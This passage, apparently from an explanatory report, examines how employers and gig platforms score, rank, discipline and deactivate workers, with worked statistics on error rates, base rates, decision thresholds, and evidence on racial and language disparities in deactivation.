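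The court upheld the objection to storing the data for 31 days because Amazon had not shown why it needed each indicator for that long. Shorter storage makes it harder for a manager to search a month of scans for reasons to discipline someone, but it could hurt a worker who needs those scans to show that a machine failed.

Before the appeal, Amazon said it would turn off the fast-scan alert and raise the idle-time limit from ten minutes to 30, SecurityWeek reported. The judgment allows the stricter settings, but the case was about collecting and storing data, so it did not settle whether ten idle minutes can justify a warning or a dismissal.

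### Cameras in vans and trucks

Employers use phones and cameras to monitor delivery drivers on the road. About a quarter of a million drivers deliver Amazon packages in the United States, according to Rosenblum's (2026) critical opinion article, *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell's "1984" Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans*. Drivers log in to an Amazon app by facial recognition at the start of each shift, and the app shows them which packages to deliver and in what order. A device on the windscreen, Netradyne's Driver•i, monitors them.

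Vehicle cameras of this kind typically work with motion sensors and satellite positioning. Software detects events such as speeding, hard braking or a driver glancing at a phone, and a fleet manager can combine these into a safety score. Haulage companies use similar equipment in trucks.

The score depends heavily on how the employer adjusts for different routes. A city driver might brake hard three times in 60 miles and 180 deliveries, while a rural driver does so four times in 200 miles and 80 deliveries. The city driver has more events per 100 miles (five versus two), but the rural driver has more per 100 deliveries (five versus fewer than two). The same camera records could therefore make either driver look more dangerous.

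Unlike a gap in a scanner log, video can show why an event happened. A driver who braked for a child in the road can use the recording as evidence, if someone watches it before issuing the warning.

### Activity and attendance in offices

Output is harder to count in office work than in parcel handling. Cheon and Erickson note that call-centre software already guides agents on their tone of voice and phone etiquette during calls. In other office jobs, employers often rely on signs of activity. Tracking software can record keystrokes, mouse movements and the program in use, and mark someone as inactive after a few minutes without input.

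These records measure output much less directly than Owen's scans do. An analyst appears idle while reading a printed contract for half an hour but busy while typing private messages. A cheap device that keeps the mouse moving can defeat the simplest systems. An employer that discovers such a device will probably treat its use as dishonesty, which can justify immediate dismissal where poor performance would bring only a warning. The employer then needs evidence that the employee faked the activity, which a low activity score does not provide.

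An employer with a strict return-to-office rule, such as Amazon's, can use door badge records to compare the days employees came in with the days it required. These records show only who entered the building, so an employee who spent the day with a client may look absent.

Many employers still assess office staff mainly through managers' reviews, but a company can limit how many employees receive each rating. Amazon sorts its employees into five performance tiers and fixes the percentage in each, according to Fortune's *Amazon's new performance review system* (2025). Some employees called the system "predatory and opaque". Forced ranking, also known as stack ranking, works badly in small groups. If a company wanted 5% of staff in the bottom tier, the manager of a team of 20 would have to place one person there, even if all 20 had done good work. In a team of eight, 5% is less than one person,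 so managers would have to pool their teams and argue over whose employee to place in the bottom tier.

### Fixed targets, rankings and ladders of warnings

An employer can judge the same shift very differently depending on whether it uses a fixed target or ranks workers against each other. Suppose Owen's building has 60 pickers and the employer considers disciplining the slowest 5% each week.

| What happens | Fixed target of 300 an hour | Slowest 5% of 60 pickers |
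|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets faster | Fewer pickers fall short | Three pickers are still the slowest |
| A breakdown slows the whole building | Most pickers may fall short | The order may hardly change |
| A breakdown slows only Owen | Owen may fall short | Owen may be among the three |
| A picker wants to know the safe speed | The employer can announce it | Nobody knows until the week ends |

A ranking corrects for trouble that affects everyone, which is an advantage in a building where the flow of orders changes daily. But it puts three names on the list every week, or 156 a year, no matter how well the group works. Foodinho's riders in Italy had the same problem when the company rescaled their scores against one another.

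An employer can limit the effect of a ranking by adding a minimum standard. In 2020 Amazon's system apparently flagged workers in the slowest 5% only if they also worked at half the expected rate or less. Under that rule, Owen would not have been flagged at his uncorrected rate of 237 an hour, even if he had come last. The Senate committee could not determine whether Amazon still applied this condition in 2024.

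Rankings also make one worker's shortcut a problem for the others. Cheon and Erickson describe a picker who printed out the barcodes for items and shelves and scanned them in one place, which cut out much of the walking and raised her recorded rate. Her shortcut would not affect Owen if he had a fixed target, but it could push him into the bottom three of a ranking.

When employers rank workers against each other, they also can't easily say in advance how fast someone must work to avoid discipline. This has brought Amazon into conflict with state laws that require warehouses to disclose their quotas. California fined Amazon $5.9 million in 2024, and the company objected that its standards were not quotas. A fixed target is clearer but can penalize workers who narrowly miss it. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said that a worker at 99.6% of the expected rate counted as underperforming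 unless the manager accepted an excuse.

Employers can attach a series of escalating warnings to a target or a ranking, to determine what happens to a worker who falls short more than once. Amazon has done this for both idle time and speed. At JFK8, an Amazon warehouse in New York, guidelines that Motherboard obtained prescribed a first written warning for 30 to 59 minutes of time off task, if it was the worker's first such case in 12 months. A total of 60 to 119 minutes in one day brought a final written warning straight away. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said that more than two hours meant instant dismissal.

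Under those rules, Owen could lose his job if all 155 minutes from Tuesday stayed on his record. If the conveyor stoppage were excused, the remaining 35 minutes would bring a first warning. If the conversation were excused too, he would get no warning. A ladder of warnings protects workers from losing their jobs over one slightly bad shift, but it gives much less protection when a large recording error moves a worker straight past the lower steps.

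How long a warning counts also matters. If Owen gets a first warning on 10 March and warnings expire after 12 months, another lapse the following February could take him to a final warning, but the same lapse in late March would lead to another first warning. Expiry helps a worker who can stay above a known target for a year. It is less reliable under a ranking, because Owen could keep up his speed for eleven months and still fall into the bottom three when faster colleagues join.

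## How often a scoring rule punishes the wrong person

A scoring rule can punish the wrong people even when every record behind it is accurate. Scores vary by chance, so some good workers will fall below a threshold they deserve to pass. Where cheating is rare, a system that wrongly flags only a small share of honest workers can still flag more of them than cheats. Two examples with illustrative numbers, a driver's rating and a fraud detector, show how large these effects can be.

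### Chance in a driver's rating

Suppose Nadia's platform removes drivers whose average rating falls below 4.6, and she drives equally well every day. In the long run, her passengers' ratings divide as follows.

| Stars | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings | 85% | 5% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

A worker whose true mean rating is 4.65 should stay under a platform rule that sets the threshold at 4.6. Her single ratings have a standard deviation, or typical spread around the mean, of about 0.95, so an average of n ratings has a standard deviation of 0.95/√n. For 100 ratings that is 0.095, which puts the threshold only about half a standard deviation below her true mean. Her average then has about a 30% chance of falling below the threshold. With 500 ratings, the number Uber uses, the chance is still about 12%.

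Moving the threshold slightly can matter more than collecting more ratings. With a threshold of 4.5, the minimum Uber gave for Minneapolis in 2023, Nadia's risk would be about 6% with 100 ratings and well under one in a thousand with 500. Chance also protects some weak drivers, since one whose true mean is 4.55 has roughly a 12% chance of averaging above 4.6 after 500 ratings.

These figures assume that errors are independent and cancel out over time. If Nadia mostly drives drunk passengers home at night, and they rate harshly, more ratings will only give a more precise measure of an unfair average. Location data has the same weakness. *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), a study of food delivery platforms, discusses couriers who appear to have stalled because their GPS position has drifted. More readings from the same phone would repeat the error, but comparing them with those of other couriers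 nearby could reveal it.

### Repeated checks

The 12% risk applies to a single check. If the platform checks Nadia four times, each time on 500 new ratings, the chance that she falls below 4.6 at least once is 1 − 0.88⁴, or 40%. After ten such checks it is 72%. Updating the average after every trip raises the risk further, because she can also fall below 4.6 between those checks. Each extra check adds little risk, since consecutive averages share almost all their ratings.

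Weekly rankings have a similar effect on Owen. If all 60 pickers in his building were equally good and luck alone decided who finished in the bottom three each week, Owen would have a 93% chance of landing there at least once over 52 weeks and a 49% chance of landing there three or more times. If three appearances in a year led to dismissal, about half the pickers would qualify for dismissal despite being no worse than the rest. Real pickers differ in speed, so the slower ones would be at greater risk, but luck would still decide many borderline cases.

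A company can allow for repeated checks when it sets the threshold. He and Loh (2026), in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, explain how they did this at Grab, a ride-hailing company in Southeast Asia where both work on fraud. Their system gives drivers and merchants a daily score for suspicious activity among their customers. They ran it on more than 1,000 drivers and merchants over more than 30 days without an attack. The highest score was about 30, so they recommended a threshold of 40.

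### Regression to the mean

Workers with the lowest scores in any month have, on average, had bad luck, so their scores will tend to rise the next month even if they work exactly as before. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If luck accounts for half the variation between drivers' averages, a group of drivers who score 0.2 below the overall average will probably be only about 0.1 below it on their next set of ratings.

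This makes warnings look more effective than they are. Owen's employer may warn the slowest pickers, see most of them speed up and conclude that the warnings worked. To find out whether they did, it would need to compare those pickers with equally slow ones who got no warning.

One possible example is Washington DC's schools, where teachers faced dismissal after two consecutive ratings of "minimally effective". *Teacher Quality Policy When Supply Matters* (Rothstein, 2013) reports that only about 14% of the teachers near the threshold for that rating in one year received it the next. Luck probably explains part of this, though the threat of dismissal may also have led some teachers to improve or leave.

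Employers can correct for luck by pulling scores based on little data towards the average, a method called shrinkage. He and Loh use it to stop a merchant with only two transactions from looking fraudulent because both happened to be suspicious. Applied to ratings, the formula is:

adjusted average = (n × driver's average + M × overall average) ÷ (n + M)

Here n is the driver's number of ratings, and M sets how strongly the overall average counts. If a new driver averages 4.40 after 20 ratings, the overall average is 4.65, and M is 100, the adjusted figure is 4.61, just above Nadia's threshold. But a driver who really is bad will also take longer to fall below it.

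Managers can make a similar adjustment using their own judgement. *Information and Employee Evaluation* (Rockoff, Staiger and colleagues, 2012) describes a randomised pilot that gave school principals estimates of their teachers' performance. The principals gave more weight to the more precise estimates. A fixed threshold on the raw average cannot do this, because it treats an average of 20 ratings the same as an average of 500.

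### When few workers cheat

Suppose that 1% of a platform's 100,000 workers commit fraud. The platform's software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. A reviewer then examines every flag and clears 80% of the innocent workers flagged, but also 10% of the guilty ones.

| | Cheats | Innocent workers | Share who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Flagged | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
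| Still flagged after review | 810 | 396 | 67% |

The software classifies about 98% of workers correctly, yet more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong. Innocent workers outnumber cheats by 99 to 1, so the 2% of innocent workers it wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of cheats it catches. Review helps a great deal, but 396 innocent people still lose their accounts and 190 cheats keep theirs. The reviewer also needs evidence that the software did not have, because someone who looks only at the same faulty GPS trace will probably repeat the software's mistake.

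The base rate is the share of people tested who are guilty. If 10% of the workers cheated, about 83% of those the same software flagged would be guilty. If only 0.1% cheated, about 4% of those flagged would be.

Employers faced this problem long before platforms existed. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considered whether US security agencies should use lie detectors to screen their staff. One example assumed that 20 of 10,000 employees were serious security violators and that the test was more accurate than polygraphs were likely to be. A threshold that caught 16 of the violators would also flag about 1,600 innocent employees, so only about 1% of the people flagged would be guilty. The council also considered a less accurate test that caught half of the guilty. If half of a group of criminal suspects were guilty, 81% of those who failed the test would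 be guilty, compared with 0.4% among staff with one violator in 1,000. A news release, *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), advised the government not to rely on polygraphs for screening.

The reason for an identity check affects how much a failure proves. Uber makes drivers and couriers verify their identity again when a customer reports suspected account sharing. Impostors are presumably more common among reported workers than among those the app selects at random, so a failed selfie check after a report is stronger evidence than one in a random check.

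Test results can hide the problem, because developers often test a detector on equal numbers of guilty and innocent cases. With 1,000 of each, the software in the example would flag 900 cheats and 20 innocent workers, so 98% of its flags would be right. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial tool that screens messages for harm, avoids this by also calculating how often flags would be right if 1%, 5% or 10% of messages were harmful. It also accounts for small samples, since a detector that flags none of 100 innocent test cases could still have a true false-positive rate of almost 4%. At that rate, if 1% of workers cheated and the software caught 90% of them, only about a fifth of its flags would be right.

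### Error rates in real systems

Measured error rates for live systems are scarce. Some of the most detailed come from Grab, where fraudsters in one market created thousands of fake passenger accounts in 2025. They used promotional codes to pay for invented trips and collected the money through complicit drivers. Honest passengers use promotional codes too, so using one was a very weak sign of fraud. He and Loh calculate that only about 16% of the accounts that used one on one day were fraudulent.

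Looking for drivers with an improbable concentration of such passengers worked much better. At a threshold of 10, the system flagged 3,650 passenger accounts, of which 3,322, or 91%, were confirmed frauds. At 40, it flagged 3,196, of which 2,994, or 94%, were confirmed. Raising the threshold therefore avoided 126 false flags but missed 328 more confirmed frauds. The error rate for drivers could be quite different. An account also counted as a confirmed fraud if Grab had blocked it after manual review, so if the software and the reviewers made the same mistake, it would count as a success.

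A system's measured error rate depends heavily on who decides which workers or customers are guilty. In a credit-card fraud at Grab, only 17% of the flagged accounts appeared on a police list of fraudsters. After staff examined the remaining flagged accounts by hand, they estimated that at least 87% of all the flags were right. The police list was incomplete, so treating everyone missing from it as innocent would have greatly overstated the error rate.

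Uber (2017) reported that well over 99% of drivers had passed its selfie identity check since the check launched the previous September. Most mismatches came from unclear profile photos rather than impostors. These figures are old, and face-matching software has changed since. Uber now says that trained agents review possible fraud before the company acts on an account.

Errors in performance scores are better studied in schools than on platforms. Many American school districts estimate a teacher's "value added", the teacher's effect on pupils' test scores after allowing for their earlier results. Schochet and Chiang (2013), in *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, estimated that when a teacher is compared with the average, the error rate is likely to be about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three.

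Reversals on appeal are a poor substitute for measuring how often a scoring rule punishes the wrong person. *FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that platforms in Washington State overturned 80% of the deactivations that drivers appealed, but drivers with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

### How sure a company should be

Since any rule makes some mistakes, a company has to decide how likely guilt must be before it removes someone. The answer depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the worker is guilty, C1 the cost of removing an innocent worker and C2 the cost of keeping a guilty one. Removal has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and keeping the worker has an expected cost of p × C2. Removal is therefore the cheaper choice when:

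p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

This rule comes from decision theory, and Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) is a standard source for it in machine learning. Günther (2026) argues in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* that judges should also choose verdicts that minimise expected costs.

If both costs are 10, the bar is 50%. The company should not remove workers on the software's flags alone, because only 31% of flagged workers are guilty, but it may remove those still under suspicion after review, of whom 67% are guilty. Suppose that a wrongful removal still costs 10 in total, but the company bears only 1, the expense of replacing a good worker, and the worker loses the other 9 in income. The company's own bar falls to 1/11, or 9%. It can then save money by removing everyone the software flags, although most of them are innocent.

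The company also has less reason to pay for review. If it bore the full cost of its mistakes, its next best choice would be to remove nobody, and the review in the example would be worth about 1.4 per flagged worker to the company. When it bears only 1 of the 10, its next best choice is to remove everyone flagged, and the review is worth about 0.24 per flagged worker. A company could therefore reject a review that would be well worth its cost if workers' losses were counted.

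A company can set a low bar even when it counts workers' losses in full. If keeping a dangerous driver causes a loss of 100, because passengers may be hurt, the bar is also 9% when the company counts the worker's full loss of 10. Weaker evidence can justify a one-day suspension than permanent removal, because a suspension harms an innocent driver much less. *Enhancing Trust and Safety in Digital Payments* (2024), a paper on detecting payment fraud, defends a system with many false positives on similar grounds: missing a fraud usually costs much more than an extra check on an honest customer, and human experts can clear the innocent later. The argument fails if the platform blocks the worker's account for weeks before anyone reviews the case.

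The cost rule does not determine the ratio between the two kinds of mistake. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the bar for conviction is 10/11, or about 91%. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) explains that this bar need not produce ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction, though many people assume it would. In the fraud example, the two mistakes are equally costly and the bar is 50%, yet the platform removes 396 innocent workers and keeps 190 cheats, a ratio of roughly two to one.

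Making a company pay for workers' losses can lead it to set a higher threshold for punishing them. Rao and colleagues describe rules in Washington State that base compensation for a wrongful deactivation on the driver's average daily earnings in the previous 12 weeks, with 12% interest. Earlier Seattle rules set a default of $200 a day if the platform did not supply or accept earnings records. At that rate, eight weeks of wrongful deactivation would cost the platform $11,200 before interest.

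But liability works only if workers can claim compensation. Suppose the company always bears 1 and pays the other 9 only to wrongly removed workers who win compensation. Its bar rises above 31% only if more than about 40% of them win. Below that, the company still does better by removing everyone flagged than by removing nobody. An appeal process that few drivers know about, or that takes more effort than the money is worth, would leave the company's incentives almost unchanged. A quick appeal also reduces the harm to drivers, because one who returns after two days has lost much less than one who returns after two months.

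### The case for dismissing many teachers

Economists have used similar reasoning to argue for dismissing large numbers of workers on imperfect scores. Staiger and Rockoff (2010), in *Searching for Effective Teachers with Imperfect Information*, modelled a school principal who cannot tell in advance which new teachers will be good. Each teacher's first-year score is the sum of lasting ability, random error and a penalty for inexperience. The principal dismisses teachers who score below a cut-off and replaces them with recruits.

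The best cut-off is the one at which a teacher who just passes is expected to be as good as the average teacher in the school. If that teacher were worse than average, the principal could improve the school by raising the cut-off. But a higher cut-off also puts beginners in more classrooms.

Staiger and Rockoff set the model's values using data from Los Angeles and New York, where more than half the variation in yearly scores did not persist. Even so, the best policy in the model was to dismiss about 80% of new teachers after one year. Halving the reliability of the scores, from 40% to 20%, still left the best rate above 70%. The rate stays high because a mistaken dismissal gives pupils a weaker beginner for a year or two, while a mistaken promotion can leave a poor teacher in place for decades. In the cost rule, this means C1 is small and C2 is large, so the bar for dismissal is low.

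The policy can raise average teaching quality and still dismiss many good teachers. If ability and error are both normally distributed and the scores are 40% reliable, dismissing the bottom 80% of recruits would remove about two-thirds of those who are better than the average recruit, and they would make up about four in ten of those dismissed. The model measures success by pupils' achievement, so it does not directly count what the dismissed teachers lose.

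Rothstein objects that schools cannot replace an unlimited number of teachers at the same salary. People will be less willing to train for a job they are likely to lose, and schools that dismiss more teachers need more applicants. In Rothstein's simulation, a school system that dismissed 20% of teachers after two years had to raise base pay by 12.6% to keep the same number of teachers. The best dismissal rate fell to about 40%, and to less than 15% under pessimistic assumptions. The published version (2015) also concludes that dismissing more teachers requires substantial salary increases. Staiger and Rockoff thought the gains to pupils would justify even doubling salaries, but they did not model how teachers would respond to the risk of dismissal.

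Both models also assume that, apart from random error, a higher score means better teaching. But teachers may try to raise their scores by concentrating on tested subjects, getting easier pupils or cheating. In an earlier version of his paper, Rothstein found that a mismatch between scores and real productivity removed nearly all the benefits of performance-based contracts and left most of the costs. More data would not solve this, just as more ratings would not help Nadia if her night-time passengers rated her unfairly.

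The objection about pay is weaker for a platform with a long queue of applicants, because it can replace drivers without offering more money. The teacher model implies that such a platform could profitably remove drivers on even weaker evidence. A removed driver still loses just as much, but the platform will not take that loss into account unless the law or the contract makes it pay for it.

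## How common deactivation is and whom it falls on

Estimates of the share of platform workers who lose access to their accounts range from under 2% to two-thirds, mainly because they measure different things. The lowest figure comes from Uber and covers permanent removals over six months. The highest comes from a survey of drivers and includes any past loss of access, even a brief one. Evidence on which workers are most at risk is weaker, and the best evidence measures customers' ratings rather than removals.

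### Surveys of drivers

The two-thirds figure comes from a California survey for *Fired by an App* (2023), a report by Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' association. Between April and July 2022, the association and the Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights group, conducted an online survey of 810 people who had driven for Uber or Lyft in the previous four years. Of these, 66% said that at least one of the companies had deactivated them at some point. Many of these deactivations were temporary; 40% of the deactivated Uber drivers and 24% of the deactivated Lyft drivers reported a permanent one.

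The association sent the survey to its members and their contacts, advertised it on Facebook and asked Chinese and Yemeni community groups to pass it on. It acknowledges that drivers may have taken part because they wanted to document a deactivation. This could greatly inflate the result. The survey result would be 67% if half of all California drivers had ever lost access and those drivers were twice as likely as others to answer, or if only a fifth had lost access but were eight times as likely to answer.

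The sample also contains an unusual number of full-time drivers. Driving was the main source of income for 81% of the sample, compared with 31% of current or recent US platform workers who relied mainly on such work in a 2021 Pew Research Center poll. The comparison is rough, since Pew also counted couriers and people who do household tasks. But the deactivated Uber drivers in California had worked for the company for 4.5 years on average and spent about 44 hours a week on the app, so they had far more chances to lose their accounts than someone who drives one day a week.

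A smaller survey in Texas found about half the California rate. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) includes answers from 127 ride-hailing and delivery workers, collected between December 2022 and March 2023. Rideshare Drivers United also helped with this survey, hiring a platform worker in each of Austin, Dallas and Houston to find participants. These recruiters posted on social media and handed out flyers at restaurants, supermarkets and places where drivers wait for passengers. Participants did not have to be members of the association, and each received a $15 gift card. In total, 476 people answered at least one question, but Human Rights Watch kept only 127 responses after removing ineligible, unreliable and fraudulent entries and outliers.

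Forty of the 127 respondents, or 31%, said they had been deactivated at least once. Human Rights Watch warns that the sample is not representative of Texas platform workers. Recruiting in the street probably reduced the share of people who took part because they had a grievance, but it also missed people who had already lost their accounts and stopped working.

Two other American surveys covered only deactivated drivers, so they cannot show how common deactivation is. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' union, surveyed 341 drivers, and the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund analysed the answers. Action Center on Race and the Economy's *Driven Out By AI* draws on 727 drivers across the United States who had been deactivated in the previous five years. Human Rights Watch published another report in May 2026, based on workers' experiences in nine countries including India,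 Kenya and Kuwait, according to JURIST's *Rights group urges binding gig worker protections in ILO platform labor treaty* (2026). These accounts cannot show how common deactivation is either.

### Company figures

Uber gives much lower numbers. Its spokesperson Freddi Goldstein said that the company permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York City drivers in the first six months of 2025 (Khafagy, 2025, *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices*). At that pace, the annual rate would be below 4%. Uber's count of drivers presumably includes people who drive only occasionally, so the risk for full-time drivers could be higher.

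Goldstein told Streetsblog NYC (2025) that "only 2 percent" of delivery workers in the same city had faced deactivation each month that year. This sounds similar to the figure for drivers, but because it is monthly, it implies a much greater risk. A courier with a 2% chance of deactivation each month has a 22% chance (1 − 0.98¹²) of being deactivated at least once in a year. The true share would be lower if the same couriers lost access repeatedly, and Goldstein's figure may include temporary blocks.

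Temporary loss of access is probably common among New York drivers too. The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber partly funds, told Khafagy that more than 4,000 of the city's ride-hailing drivers got their accounts back in 2024 through its process. Those drivers would not appear in a count of permanent deactivations. Some may have lost access in earlier years, so the number cannot be added to Uber's.

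Foodinho's Italian records for 2022 provide the closest figure to a measured deactivation rate. They show about 17 deactivations for every 100 active riders, although some of the deactivated accounts may have belonged to people who made no deliveries that year.

| Workers | What was counted | Period | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, New York City | Permanent deactivation | Six months | Under 2% | Company statement |
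| Uber couriers, New York City | Deactivation | One month | 2% | Company statement |
| Foodinho riders, Italy | Deactivated accounts | One year | About 17% | Company records |
| 127 platform workers, Texas | Any deactivation | Ever | 31% | Volunteers' answers |
| 810 Uber and Lyft drivers, California | Any deactivation | Ever | 66% | Volunteers' answers |

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a worker with a 10% yearly risk of some kind of deactivation would have a 34% chance of experiencing one within four years. Company records would still give a better estimate of the rate than surveys, because they include workers who never answer questionnaires. Seattle requires platforms to file quarterly records on deactivations. Such records are most useful when they separate brief blocks from permanent removals and state how many people were working.

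### The reasons workers hear

In California, 30% of the deactivated drivers said the company had given them no reason. Among those who did get one, 42% said it was a customer's complaint and 10% a low rating. Rideshare Drivers United also presents the 42% as a share of all deactivated drivers. If it applies only to those who got a reason, about 29% of all the deactivated drivers were told it was a complaint.

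Uber, by contrast, says background-check problems are the leading reason for deactivation, according to Entrepreneur's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Are Getting Kicked Off Their Driver Apps Spontaneously*. Both accounts could be true, since a driver whose check has been delayed may be less likely to fill in a survey about unfair treatment than a driver accused by a passenger of drunk driving.

Low ratings explain few of the California cases by either account. The deactivated Uber drivers reported an average rating of 4.8, well above the minimums known for US cities. Mr Chen, a driver in San Jose, was deactivated over a passenger's complaint. He returned a phone that the passenger had left in his car, and the passenger then accused him of blackmail. He offered the company his dashcam video and his messages with the passenger, but it rejected his appeal. The survey team interviewed him and checked the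 write-up with him, but this is still his version of the dispute.

In New York, Uber attributed drivers' permanent deactivations largely to fraud and safety incidents, and couriers' deactivations to fraud and theft. But Goldstein conceded to Streetsblog NYC that Uber considers it fraud whenever a courier strays from the suggested route. One courier complained to the city of being falsely accused of "fraudulently prolonging trip time". The number of fraud cases therefore does not show how many couriers were stealing.

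Nearly half of the deactivated workers in the Texas survey said the platform had eventually cleared them. Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign of a high error rate. But these were fewer than 20 people reporting their own outcomes, and the figure includes only mistakes that a platform admitted, so the true share of mistaken deactivations could be higher or lower.

### Differences by race

In the California survey, 69% of drivers of colour had experienced deactivation, compared with 57% of white drivers. If the sample had been random, the margin of error on that 12-point gap would be about eight points either way. A more serious problem is that the raw percentages do not adjust for possible differences between the groups in hours, years of driving, cities and reasons for answering the survey.

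Drivers describe a plausible way for customers' prejudice to get them deactivated. Half of those who reported racial discrimination said the customer had also filed a complaint against them. Derwin, a Black driver in Fresno, said he cancelled two rides after passengers made racist remarks and found each time that he could not work the next day. Forty-five percent of all deactivated drivers in the survey believed that discrimination had caused their deactivation. They would usually have had no way to confirm this, since they could not see the complaint or how the company treated similar complaints against white drivers.

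Uber can remove a driver's access after one incident for some serious accusations, but for less severe ones it looks for a pattern. Its *Driver access to the platform* (2023) says the company may then consider the driver's number of trips. This protects drivers who get more complaints because they make more trips, but not those who get more complaints per trip because some passengers are prejudiced.

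In the New York survey, 95% of the deactivated drivers identified as people of colour and nearly 69% were Asian. These percentages would need to be compared with the makeup of the city's whole driver workforce to show a disparity. The union that collected the answers may also have reached some communities better than others. Lyft told Khafagy that the findings did not represent New York drivers on its platform.

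### Stars and thumbs

A study of customers' ratings provides stronger evidence of racial bias. *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality* (Botelho, Jun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) used records from a home-services platform in the United States and Canada. The data covered 100,759 completed jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*. Customers rated workers out of five stars until the platform suddenly switched to a thumbs up or thumbs down.

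| | White workers | Non-white workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the switch | 4.79 stars | 4.72 stars |
| Pay before the switch | $1.00 | $0.91 |
| Thumbs up after the switch | 95.9% | 95.4% |

The platform used ratings to calculate pay, so a difference of 0.07 stars led to a 9% difference in income. After the switch, the researchers no longer found a racial gap in ratings or pay. Rice Business specifies that the disparity disappeared for new workers.

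The switch was a natural experiment. The platform did not announce it, so customers and workers could not adjust their behaviour in advance. The gap disappeared suddenly when only the rating scale changed, which suggests that the new scale was the reason. A change in the workforce or in social attitudes might have explained a gradual decline over several years.

If white workers had really been slightly better, five stars might have recorded the difference, while the less precise thumbs scale might have hidden it. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* therefore also reports online experiments in which people rated identical work by white and non-white workers. Participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality gave non-white workers lower ratings on the five-star scale, and the thumbs scale weakened this effect. Telling people to judge only whether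 the work was good or bad also weakened it, even when they still used stars.

The researchers argue that a customer can take off one star and still feel generous, whereas a thumbs down plainly means bad work. Their results come from one company and cover only male workers. The Institute for Gender and the Economy suggests that switching from stars to thumbs up or down might also reduce bias related to gender, age or disability, but says this needs further research.

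The study measured ratings and pay but not deactivation, so the effect of bias on deactivation has to be inferred. Suppose a platform removes workers whose average falls below 4.6, and individual ratings vary as much as Nadia's do. Over 100 ratings, a worker with a true mean of 4.79 has about a 2% chance of falling below the threshold, and a worker with a true mean of 4.72 has about a 10% chance. Over 500 ratings, both chances are well under 1%. A small bias would therefore matter most for new workers and for workers whose ratings are already close to the minimum.

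Other research suggests that customers' bias extends beyond this platform. In a study of TaskRabbit and Fiverr that Rideshare Drivers United cites, Hannák and colleagues (2017) found significantly lower ratings for workers they perceived to be Black. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes evidence from a national American restaurant chain that customers may also discriminate by race and gender in their feedback on employees.

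### The Manjang case

Face checks can also put workers at a disadvantage because of their race. The best-known legal case involves Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who started working for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. He repeatedly had trouble with its selfie checks, and the company removed him in 2021.

That October, Manjang filed a claim with an employment tribunal for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, and the App Drivers and Couriers Union paid for the case, according to the commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. The union argued that the number of selfies the app had required him to take amounted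 to racial harassment.

Uber asked the tribunal to strike out the claim, arguing that human error, rather than the software, had caused Manjang to lose access, and that the error had nothing to do with his race (BCLP, 2024). The judge refused in 2022 and largely confirmed that ruling in September 2023 (Moss, 2024, *Uber Eats settles driver’s facial recognition discrimination claim*).

The two sides settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum, about eight months before the final hearing was due. Manjang had already got his account back and was still delivering for Uber Eats, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. The tribunal never decided whether the software was biased, as BCLP points out, although some reports of the settlement describe it as biased. To decide this, the tribunal would have needed evidence of how often Black couriers and others failed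 the checks, and of how Uber's staff handled the failures.

In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested commercial face-matching software and found that it wrongly rejected darker-skinned people and women more often than lighter-skinned people and men. The institute also warned that poor images increase such errors, a particular problem for couriers who take selfies at night or in a car. The tests did not cover deactivations at Uber, and software has changed since then. Human Rights Watch reports that a British union has documented at least 35 Uber drivers who lost their accounts, apparently because of face-check errors. This confirms that the problem recurs, but it gives no failure rate because the union counted only cases it knew about.

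### Language and disability

In the California survey, deactivation rates differed more by language than by race. Deactivation had affected 61% of drivers fluent in English, 78% of those with limited English and 86% of those who spoke none. The last group was only about 3% of the sample, or some two dozen people. Community groups had also helped to find Chinese- and Arabic-speaking drivers, and may have known these drivers because the drivers had come to them for help with a deactivation.

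A real effect is still plausible, because a driver with little English may misunderstand a passenger's instructions, miss a warning in the app or struggle to answer an accusation before a brief suspension becomes a long one. Of the drivers who blamed discrimination for their deactivation, 30% mentioned their accent or English. The survey cannot separate the effects of customer prejudice, difficulties with the app and the way it recruited participants.

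Human Rights Watch bases its concern about disabled workers on how the tracking works, not on a measure of how often they lose their accounts. It argues that disabled and older workers may face penalties for exceeding rigid time limits when they cannot request an adjustment. A courier who walks slowly could have the same record as one who deliberately delays a delivery. Face checks may also pose a risk for people with some disabilities, but the 2019 test results that Human Rights Watch cites concern skin colour and sex.

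### What losing an account costs

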